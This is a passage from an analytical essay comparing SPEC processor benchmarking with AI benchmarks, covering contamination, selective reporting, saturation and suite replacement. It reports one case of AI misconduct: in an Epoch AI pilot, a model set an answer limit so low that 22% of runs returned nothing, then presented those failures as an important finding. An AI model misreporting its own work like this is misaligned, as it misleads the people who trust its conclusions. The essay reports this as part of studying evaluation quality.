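SPEC therefore also relies on disclosure and review. *A Retrospective Look at SPEC Benchmarking* (Henning, 2022) lists the main rules: everyone must run the same source code on the same data, fully disclose the test conditions, and check that the output is correct. The output check matters because, as one benchmarker in Henning's talk noted, a program can run as fast as anyone likes if its answers need not be correct. SPEC's members also review one another's results.

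A SPEC (2025) report on one server lists the compiler version, operating system, firmware, file system, memory modules and power settings, as well as the time for each program. It marks the peak score as "Not Run", since only the base score is compulsory. Recording the compiler version makes it possible to search thousands of old results for those that used a particular compiler. For many AI scores, outsiders lack comparable information about the prompt, the software around the model and the number of attempts.

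### When tuning helps real programs

Processor makers have long argued that improving software to run tests faster is legitimate. Dixit, who worked at IBM, said it was "simply not true" that such gains are cheating. Buyers use a processor with a compiler, and many improvements that companies made for SPEC's programs also sped up customers' programs.

Case agreed that blocking was an important compiler advance, useful in many real programs. But Case argued that matrix300 had too much weight in the suite, so the score exaggerated how much blocking would help with typical work.

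An improvement should count towards progress to the extent that it helps with work outside the test. A tester can estimate this by trying a new compiler on programs that its makers did not use in development. If a change makes one test nine times as fast and similar programs outside the suite twice as fast, the twofold gain is the better estimate of progress on that kind of work.

Tuning can also build up as a suite ages. Mashey wrote in 1995 that benchmarks "degrade over time" as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them". A later example is libquantum, the outlier in SPEC's 2006 suite. The top machines of 2010 ran it more than 600 times as fast as the reference machine. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, plot later results that reach about 10,000 times the reference speed, while results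 on another program, astar, stay below about 50 times. An increase from 600 to 10,000 on one of the suite's 12 integer programs raises the overall score by about 26%. Some of libquantum's speedup came from real improvements, such as additional processor cores, but few other programs could use them so well. SPEC left libquantum out of its 2017 suite.

### Contamination

AI developers can raise test scores in several ways, some unintentional, such as contamination. One way to measure the effect of contamination is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and compare a model's scores on the two.

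In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) commissioned more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a widely used public set of school arithmetic problems. People wrote the new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems correctly.

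Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation explained part of the difference. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. The trend in the best GSM8K scores was therefore probably close to right, but some smaller models looked closer to the leaders than they were.

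That result is from 2024 and concerns short arithmetic questions. SWE-bench Verified, a later test of programming, had more serious problems. Its 500 tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, come from public open-source projects, and automated tests check each solution. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that SWE-bench Verified was the fourth most popular benchmark in 2025 announcements of closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

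In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure leading models, for two reasons. For some tasks, leading models from several companies could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the task description. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which could reject working solutions. Some tests, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the task description.

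Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. The audit implies at least 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was about 81%, which left little room for ordinary improvement. A model that had memorised the original fixes could still gain points on the faulty tasks, because it might reproduce the function names that the tests required. A rise in score late in such a benchmark's use may therefore reflect more memorisation and less progress in programming than an equal rise earlier.

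### Training for the type of question

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using any of the test's questions. For instance, training on multiple-choice science questions can improve a model's score on other multiple-choice science questions. This is not cheating, and some of the skill may be useful. But it can make newer models look better than older ones simply because their developers gave them more practice.

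To measure the effect of developers knowing the test, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared more than 50 models released before and after November 2023 in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Among models trained with the same computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on the multiple-choice test MMLU and about 17 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on relevant practice material and tested them all again. The older models caught up enough that the newer ones no longer had a significant advantage. Most of the apparent improvement at a given level of computing power therefore seems to have come from preparation for the type of task.

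Anyone who took the 17 points as a general improvement in training methods would have overestimated how much it would help on unfamiliar tasks. The additional practice was still useful to someone who wanted a model to solve arithmetic problems in 2022. The comparison also held computing power fixed, so it left out any progress developers made by training larger models with more of it.

### Choosing which scores to publish

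A company can make its model look better by publishing only its best results. Baack and colleagues examined the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they recorded, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

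These figures show that readers can rarely compare many models using announcements alone. They don't show how much selection inflates scores, because Baack and colleagues could count only the results that companies chose to highlight. A company may choose different tests for good reasons, for example because its model generates speech or works mainly with code. The study also left out model cards, the more technical documents where companies often report further results.

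Suppose a company runs ten tests, all with a true expected score of 70%, and chance moves each result with a standard deviation of three points. If the company publishes only its three best results, they will average about 73.2%. With 20 tests, the best three will average about 74.4%. A company that moved from ten tests to 20 would therefore appear to have improved by 1.2 points, even though its model hadn't changed.

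In September 1992, Case found that processor makers still often quoted scores from the 1989 suite, eight months after it was replaced, because those scores were usually higher.

Artificial Analysis avoids much of this problem by running the same tests on every model in its index. Collections of published results are more exposed to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes scores from outside sources in its data, and uses the highest score when a model has several from different test set-ups. This favours models tested more often, because the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single score.

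### Entering many versions on a leaderboard

Repeated entries can have the same effect on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will then average about 20 points above the true level, an advantage that a company entering only one version doesn't get.

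The versions also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of product development. Votes cast after release can correct a rating that was high by chance, if the site stops counting the votes that were used to choose the version. Private testing does more lasting damage if the company enters a version tuned to please voters and then releases a different one.

Access to data from the contests can also help developers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. To test the value of such data, they trained otherwise similar models on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the score on MMLU did not improve. However, ArenaHard may capture preferences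 that matter to users and that MMLU does not measure.

### How much do publicised benchmarks inflate estimates of ability?

The examples above show that tuning can affect individual benchmarks, but a suite may combine dozens. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a test of the wider effect. If companies tune their models to the benchmarks they publicise, or publish only their good results, those benchmarks should give higher estimates of ability than others.

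The researchers classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading AI companies had publicly reported a score on it. They compared the nine benchmarks that met this definition with ten that none of the companies had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similarly difficult.

To put the two groups on the same scale, the researchers included one benchmark in both as an anchor, with its difficulty and slope fixed. They estimated every model's ability once from each group and calculated the average difference between the two estimates. They repeated this with different benchmarks as the anchor.

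On average, the publicised benchmarks gave estimates only 0.12 units higher. The paper describes this as two months of progress, but at its estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, it is about 2.6 months. That is small compared with several years of progress, but not negligible when comparing two models. The paper's estimates for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3, for example, differ by only 0.14 units.

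The researchers also checked whether chance could explain the gap. For each anchor, they randomly divided the other benchmarks into two groups 100 times. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of these divisions produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. The paper therefore found no statistically significant evidence that companies were tuning to benchmarks or publishing selectively.

This is useful evidence against the idea that leading models' scores come mostly from tuning. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the average p-value of 0.22 suggests that a gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant.

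The two groups may also have been too similar, because a company can train on a benchmark's type of question without publishing a score, and contamination can affect any public test. The researchers left out systems that developers had built around a particular benchmark, such as special software for SWE-bench Verified. That was sensible for estimating models' general ability, but it removed some of the most obvious cases of tuning.

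The statistical method itself can hide inflation. It estimates a model's score from slope × (ability − difficulty). Suppose that tuning adds 0.3 units to every model's apparent ability on the publicised benchmarks, but not on the anchor. The method can explain the higher scores equally well by lowering the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks by 0.3:

(ability + 0.3) − difficulty = ability − (difficulty − 0.3).

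The estimates of ability would not change, and the test would find no gap.

The same can happen if tuning helps more capable models more. Suppose it adds 10% to each model's ability on the publicised benchmarks. Then

1.1 × ability − difficulty = 1.1 × (ability − difficulty/1.1),

so the method can treat these benchmarks as having a steeper slope and a lower difficulty. Again, it could find no gap between the two groups, even though scores on the publicised benchmarks had risen faster than ability. The test is better at detecting uneven tuning, such as heavy tuning by a few companies, than tuning that increases steadily across the industry.

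It also measures the average gap across all models but does not check whether newer models have a larger gap, which matters more for a trend.

### How inflation affects a trend

A measured ability is the true ability plus any inflation from tuning, contamination or selection. The measured gain between two years is therefore the true gain plus the change in inflation. In the table below, true ability rises by one unit every year:

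| Pattern of inflation | Inflation in years 1 to 5 | Measured yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | steady |
| Grows as the tests age | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | steady but 20% too fast |
| Starts suddenly in year 3 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1, 1 | one false leap |
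| Grows until new tests replace the old in year 4 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.6, 1.2 | one false slowdown |

Constant inflation makes every system look better than it is but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Inflation that grows with a test's age makes progress on a frozen suite look too fast, as libquantum did for processors. A sudden change, such as the compiler for matrix300, creates a false leap. New tests can remove the inflation, but the correction may then look like a slowdown, even if the old and new scores are otherwise on the same scale. (Whether private tests stay free of inflation for longer is a separate question.)

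For this purpose, inflation has to be constant in units of ability rather than in percentage points. On the response curve used earlier, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 units of estimated ability, while raising one from 93% to 98% adds 1.3. If contamination causes the first increase in an early model's score and the second in a later model's, the measured gain in points is still correct, but converting the scores into ability overstates the improvement by 1.1 units.

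The 0.12-unit gap in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of the possible effect on AI trends. If the whole gap built up over two years, it would account for 0.06 of the measured growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 11%. If it built up in a single year, it would account for about 22%. If it was constant from the start, it would not affect the growth rate.

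## Do the tests resemble the work that people want to know about?

A suite can mislead even if nobody has tuned a product for it, because its tests may differ from the work that people care about. Representativeness is how closely a suite's tests resemble the work that someone draws conclusions about. Poor representativeness became a serious problem for processor buyers in the 1980s, when many of the usual tests were small artificial programs.

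### From artificial programs to real ones

Two of the best-known benchmarks were Whetstone, which Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed in the 1970s, and Dhrystone, which Reinhold Weicker published in 1984. Each was a short program whose mix of operations was based on studies of how often typical programs used each kind. Whetstone concentrated on floating-point arithmetic, and Dhrystone on whole numbers, text and calls between parts of a program. Neither produced output that a user would want. Henning describes both as "synthetic" collections of program fragments.

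A compiler can often shorten such a program without changing its output by deleting dead code, which is any calculation whose result the program never uses. In a manufacturer's 1985 performance guide that Henning examined, the test programs IFTEST and LITTL had a running time of zero because the compiler had detected dead code. Dhrystone had a milder form of the same weakness, and in 1988 Weicker released a second version that made its work harder to delete. If a compiler removes four seconds of work from a ten-second test, the score rises by 67%, even though the processor is no faster.

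Dhrystone differed from large programs in other ways too. It fit in a modest cache, so it hardly tested how quickly a machine could fetch data from main memory. It also spent much of its time copying and comparing short pieces of text. Two machines with equal Dhrystone scores could therefore perform very differently when running a database or a large compiler.

The 1985 guide included ten pages on how long seven processor models took to carry out individual instructions. As Henning points out, customers didn't know whether their own applications relied on the fast instructions or the slow ones. SPEC's founders therefore started from real application programs, although matrix300 shows that they didn't fully succeed in 1989. SPEC had to relearn the lesson while preparing its 2017 suite, when one author submitted 11 small programs and none was included in the final version.

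### How SPEC chooses programs, and what its rules leave out

SPEC began work on its 2026 suites in 2020. According to Silber-Chaussumier, SPEC ran a public search for programs and offered up to $9,000 to people whose programs it used. The search and the SPEC committee's own research produced 70 candidates, and the committee chose 38 of them as new application workloads.

The committee wants modern code with many users, and it wants the running time to be spread across the program, which was not true of matrix300. Henning lists 14 such criteria and says subjective ones are inevitable. The criteria can conflict, since a program with millions of users may be old. A real application can still make a poor test if the committee gives it an unsuitable workload. A recurring problem is a test that uses only two of the hundreds of functions in a library.

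Programs must also run correctly on many kinds of processor, operating system and compiler, since a program that runs on only one maker's chips can't be used to compare them with another's. In a statement published by SPEC, the developers of MiniZinc, which solves scheduling and other constraint problems, report that making it portable uncovered about a dozen faults. They also fixed these in their public version, which helps to keep the benchmark close to the software that people use.

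The other main rules keep the measurement focused on the processor and memory. According to ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, SPEC keeps file reading and writing to a minimum and aims for programs to spend at least 95% of their time in their own code instead of the operating system's. It also removes sources of randomness so that every machine does the same work.

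These rules leave out a good deal of ordinary computing. The suites have no user-interface tasks and little waiting for storage. They also exclude code written for one processor's special instructions, which makers of video software often use where speed matters most. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds, with 60 spent on calculation and 40 on storage and the operating system. A processor that calculates twice as fast cuts the total to 70 seconds, so the user sees a 43% gain in speed instead of 100%. The narrower measurement is more useful to someone designing a processor, because a faster disk can't make up for a slow chip in the score. SPEC has a separate benchmark for whole workstations.

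### Near duplicates

A suite of real programs can still give too much weight to one kind of work. In a 2007 study, Phansalkar, Joshi and John checked SPEC's 2006 suite for this problem. They ran the programs on several machines and used the processors' built-in counters to record how each program behaved, such as how often it failed to find data in the cache. They used principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few, and grouped the programs that behaved alike. Six of the 12 integer programs and eight of the 17 floating-point programs supplied most of the information in the suite.

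Near-duplicate programs affect a trend because an average counts each one separately. Suppose four of a suite's ten programs depend on cache size, and a larger cache doubles their speed. The suite's geometric mean rises by 32%. If the suite had only one such program alongside the six others, the same cache would raise the score by 10%. Which figure is right depends on how much of people's work behaves like those four programs, and that can't be determined by counting programs in the suite.

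### How a frozen suite falls behind

SPEC took 11 years to replace its 2006 suite. Henning attributes the delay partly to long arguments over which methods of running code in parallel to allow, how long a test should take and how much memory it should need. A licence review near the end also found code marked as unpublished and proprietary to AT&T, which the committee had to replace.

By 2026, according to Silber-Chaussumier, SPEC's 2017 suites no longer fully captured how demanding applications performed on modern hardware, because memory designs had changed, processors had more cores and open-source software had become more important. ServeTheHome reports that SPEC dropped most of the 2017 programs and gave even long-standing ones, such as compilers and image-processing libraries, more modern workloads.

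The new suites cover compiling, media, AI, chip design, networking, databases and scientific computing. One program, graph500, searches networks of linked items. Its author, David Bader, says in SPEC's collection of statements that it uses memory in the same irregular way as a growing class of applications. Other programs simulate brain cells and computer networks, or compare biological sequences. Ampere Computing, a chip maker, says it helped develop a new test mode for the mixed workloads of real data centres. The people making these statements have an interest in the suite, but the statements do show kinds of work that SPEC wanted to add.

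This drift can distort a trend in either direction. Suppose new chips run the programs in an old suite 10% faster each year, while a newer kind of software speeds up by 30% a year. After nine years, the old programs run 2.4 times as fast and the newer ones 10.6 times as fast. A frozen suite would show only the first figure, no matter how much of people's work had moved to the newer software. It can also overstate progress. If caches grow until they hold all of an old program's data, that program may speed up dramatically while current programs, which handle more data, gain much less.

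### AI tests favour work that a computer can mark

Makers of AI benchmarks prefer tasks that a computer can mark, such as a sum with one right answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR acknowledged five ways in which the tasks in its original suite differed from real ones, one of which was automatic scoring.

Developers can also train models on such tasks more easily. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training process strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. A computer can quickly check millions of attempts at a sum, but checking whether a research plan is sensible takes an expert's time, and the result may not be clear for months.

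Scores on these tests may therefore rise faster than ability at other work. Suppose models' ability grows by 1 unit a year on tasks that are easy to check and by 0.6 units on tasks that are hard to check. A suite that gives 90% of its weight to the easy-to-check tasks would show growth of 0.96 units a year. For a job split evenly between the two kinds, average growth would be 0.8 units, so the suite would overstate it by 20%. The gap is larger for projects that need both kinds of work, because once the easy-to-check part is almost certain to succeed, getting better at it hardly helps.

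Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, areas that developers had deliberately targeted. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR tested both kinds of task in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. It also reports time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

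Models did worse on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

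However, lower performance doesn't prove slower growth. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar was presumably lower than METR's standard for a design it would actually use. That may be fast progress, but we can't tell from these labels whether it was faster or slower than a doubling on the coding tasks. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

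*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives another reason for caution. Models' skill at tasks like proposing research ideas may improve for some time without making them noticeably more useful, and then seem to appear suddenly. Pass/fail marking has the same effect, except that here the pass mark is a person's judgement of usefulness. The piece also cites METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests.

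Companies' own records provide some evidence of a widening gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that time horizons inferred from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times those that OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the benchmark trend. The companies' tasks and ways of estimating human time may differ from METR's. Because four months is a short period, the comparison is stronger evidence of a gap in time horizons than of a lasting difference in their growth rates.

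### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argued that researchers had mostly been "searching under the streetlight" by tracking what benchmarks could easily measure. It proposed giving up some rigour and regularly testing models on tasks that people do at work. It tried this on tasks from author Anson Ho's job, and the AI failed all of them.

Epoch AI then extended the experiment to other employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the models' work against a list of requirements for each task, which set out the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model.

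Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A report like that could meet many of the requirements and still mislead someone who trusted its conclusion.

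*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the November round, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

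The two rounds also suggest different trends for the two companies. Anthropic's best average rose from 65% to about 82% in a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%, even though GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra did. This comparison is valid only if the tasks and the strictness of the marking stayed the same, and it uses very few tasks. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and a 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If it varies by 30 points, the standard error is about 9 points, and chance is a more plausible explanation.

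The tasks also come from a single research organisation with its own house style. Hong and colleagues describe a cluttered chart from Fable 5.1 and a clean one from an Epoch designer, and another employer might care less about that difference. Hand grading has drawbacks, but replacing it with AI grading would have been risky here, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

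Epoch AI already chooses its tasks partly by whether models fail at them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed on the list as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the October average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

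Another test built from professional work puts the models in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rates it poorly at software engineering. Lee reports a similar split within Epoch AI's index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Which model leads depends on how much of each kind of work the suite contains.

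Kan and colleagues argue that anyone tracking the leading models should test them where they will have the most effect, rather than choose fields by their share of the economy. They reason that many ordinary tasks already don't justify the price of the best model. This approach is reasonable for following the frontier, but it can't show how fast AI is improving at the work of the economy as a whole, because it leaves out fields such as government and real estate by design.

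Tasks written by professionals may still differ from ordinary work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks include many irrelevant files, as real work does, but about 90% of the tasks require a text response. The benchmark's makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI finds it unclear how much this reduced their resemblance to ordinary work.

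### Do tests of the same thing agree?

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 tested capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, such as bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers grouped the tests by what each benchmark's makers said it measured. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would. The team set aside four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, leaving 48.

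Capability tests with the same label agreed with each other, but tests with different labels often agreed just as well. Summarisation was the exception. Safety tests with the same label often disagreed, and some pairs labelled as tests of refusal or bias had correlations near or below zero.

The researchers also hid 20% of the individual answers from a pair of benchmarks and predicted them in two ways, first by giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then by giving it a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. Using separate abilities raised the average score by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The increase was 0.062 for tests of refusing harmful requests paired with tests of refusing harmless ones, so those two kinds of test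 do seem to measure different things.

How tests were marked strongly influenced whether their results agreed. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as well as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between tests marked by a language model and all others, the label no longer predicted agreement. A suite of only multiple-choice tests may therefore miss differences between models that appear in longer answers, even if it covers many subjects.

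A mislabeled benchmark can also produce a misleading trend. BBQ is meant to test for social bias. In one example, it tells a model only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, and that BBQ is often the only bias test companies report in recent model releases. As models reason better, their BBQ scores could rise even if their biases stayed the same.

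Capability tests probably agree partly because the models chosen varied widely in size, with the open ones ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and the analysis didn't adjust for this general ability. Desai and colleagues also left out tests that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so their results provide little evidence about whether short tests agree with performance on long, open-ended work. The findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

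### The case for narrow tests

A narrow test with automatic marking has advantages. On a benchmark of 1,000 independent questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than a set of 11 varied projects could give. Researchers can also rerun the benchmark on an old model and apply exactly the same marking. Desai and colleagues collected their results with about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip, whereas experts would need years to grade a comparable number of projects by hand.

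Narrow tests also often rank models similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 among Epoch AI's benchmarks. A few cheap tests may be enough to estimate roughly how capable a new model is, and a twentieth test of mathematical reasoning will add little to that estimate. A narrow test can also help a developer find out what has improved by isolating one skill, much as SPEC isolates the processor from the disk.

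But the agreement is mostly among tests that share a filter, so it can't show that they track work the filter excludes. To check that, researchers need results from the same models over several years, both on tasks that pass the filter and on tasks that don't. Epoch AI's two rounds cover two months, and METR's ratings of evaluation designs cover about a year.

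## What happens to a trend when a suite is retired and replaced?

A suite can stop being useful because the best systems have saturated it, developers have tuned their products to it, or people's work has changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave all three reasons for updating its Intelligence Index in September 2026. Leading models had saturated one test, and the company wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions to make the results harder for AI companies to game. Replacing the tests addresses these problems, but the old and new scores no longer form a continuous trend.

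### How many AI benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age and whether its questions were public. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum possible score. They use the term stagnation when those scores are indistinguishable but well below the maximum, a state that a new kind of model can end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

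The researchers measure saturation with the index e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models tie and 0.37 when the gap is one standard error. The researchers count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

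The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. Treating the test as having about 32 questions gives the gap a standard error of 7.5 points and a saturation index of 0.75, which is high. With all 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points and the index is almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore stronger evidence for that ranking than for the number of saturated benchmarks.

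The formula uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest achievable score, so some of the 29 tests may be stagnant rather than saturated. The finding that larger tests saturate less also follows partly from the formula itself, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Keeping a test private did not measurably protect it from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect. Privacy mainly protects against contamination, and a private test will still saturate once models can answer its questions without having seen them in training. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

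### How SPEC moves from one suite to the next

SPEC has replaced its processor suites six times. Its *Retired Benchmarks* gives most of the dates. SPEC has considered the 1989 suite obsolete since June 1993.

| Old suite | Successor | When SPEC ended the old suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 1992 | June 1993 |
| 1992 | 1995 | no date given |
| 1995 | 2000 | July 2000 |
| 2000 | 2006 | February 2007 |
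| 2006 | 2017 | January 2018 |
| 2017 | 2026 | November 2026 |

Old and new suites overlap for some months at each change. In the latest change, SPEC released the 2026 suites on 5 May (SPEC, 2026). Until 10 August, testers could submit results on either generation. From then until 2 November, SPEC published a 2017 result only if the tester also submitted the corresponding 2026 result for the same machine and configuration. It then stopped accepting 2017 results, and it lists the old suites as retired from 17 November. Owners may still publish 2017 scores elsewhere if they disclose the retirement.

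A machine tested on both suites allows their scores to be compared, because the machine stays the same while the tests change. Suppose machine A scores 12 on the old suite and 6 on the new one, so old scores are halved to convert them to the new scale. Machine C, from 2020, has only an old score of 8, which converts to 4. Machine B, from 2027, has only a new score of 7.5, so it is about 1.9 times as fast as C, although no one has tested them on the same suite.

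SPEC required paired results from the 2017 and 2026 suites to encourage companies to publish 2026 scores, not to make the suites comparable. Testers can use different compilers and settings for each suite, so a difference between a machine's two scores can partly reflect its software. SPEC warns that the correlation between the two generations will be "far from perfect". Even the programs that SPEC kept from 2017 are a poor basis for linking the two sets of scores, because their updated versions may perform differently.

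ServeTheHome ran both generations of the suite on three machines, with chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. When the machines ran one copy of each integer program, their 2026 scores were 55% to 58% of their 2017 scores. On floating-point programs, the figure was 54% for the Intel machine and 46% for the Nvidia machine. Using the Intel machine's ratio to convert the Nvidia machine's 2017 floating-point score would therefore give a result about 17% too high, an error larger than a year's progress at recent rates. These were unofficial runs, and the three machines mostly kept their relative positions.

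### Long histories of processor speed

Nobody has run a single suite on every important processor released since the 1980s, so long histories depend on converting scores from one suite to the next. In *CPU DB*, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues describe a Stanford database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. To convert scores between two suites, they take all the systems with scores on both, divide each new score by the old one, and use the geometric mean of the ratios as the conversion factor. Applying these factors in turn puts a score from 1989 on the scale of the 2006 suite.

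In Dixit's tables for the 1989 and 1992 suites, the four machines' floating-point scores on the newer suite were 60%, 65%, 79% and 83% of their scores on the older one, which gives a conversion factor of 0.71. This factor is right for the average of the four machines, but it gives the IBM 6000/560 a converted score of 102, 19% above its actual score of 85.5, and the Sun SPARCstation 2 a converted score of 19.4, 14% below its actual score of 22.7.

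Some histories go back further but rely on weaker links between benchmarks. *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, a 1995 article, converted scores for Intel's 386 chips using results for 486 chips on the 1989 and 1992 suites. It then used Dhrystone, a small artificial program from 1984, to add the older 8088 and 80286.

The best-known history is the growth chart in Hennessy and Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, which also uses computers with scores on two generations of SPEC suites. The latest version, in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), compares each machine with a VAX 11/780 from 1978 and gives these growth rates for integer programs:

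| Period | Growth per year | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
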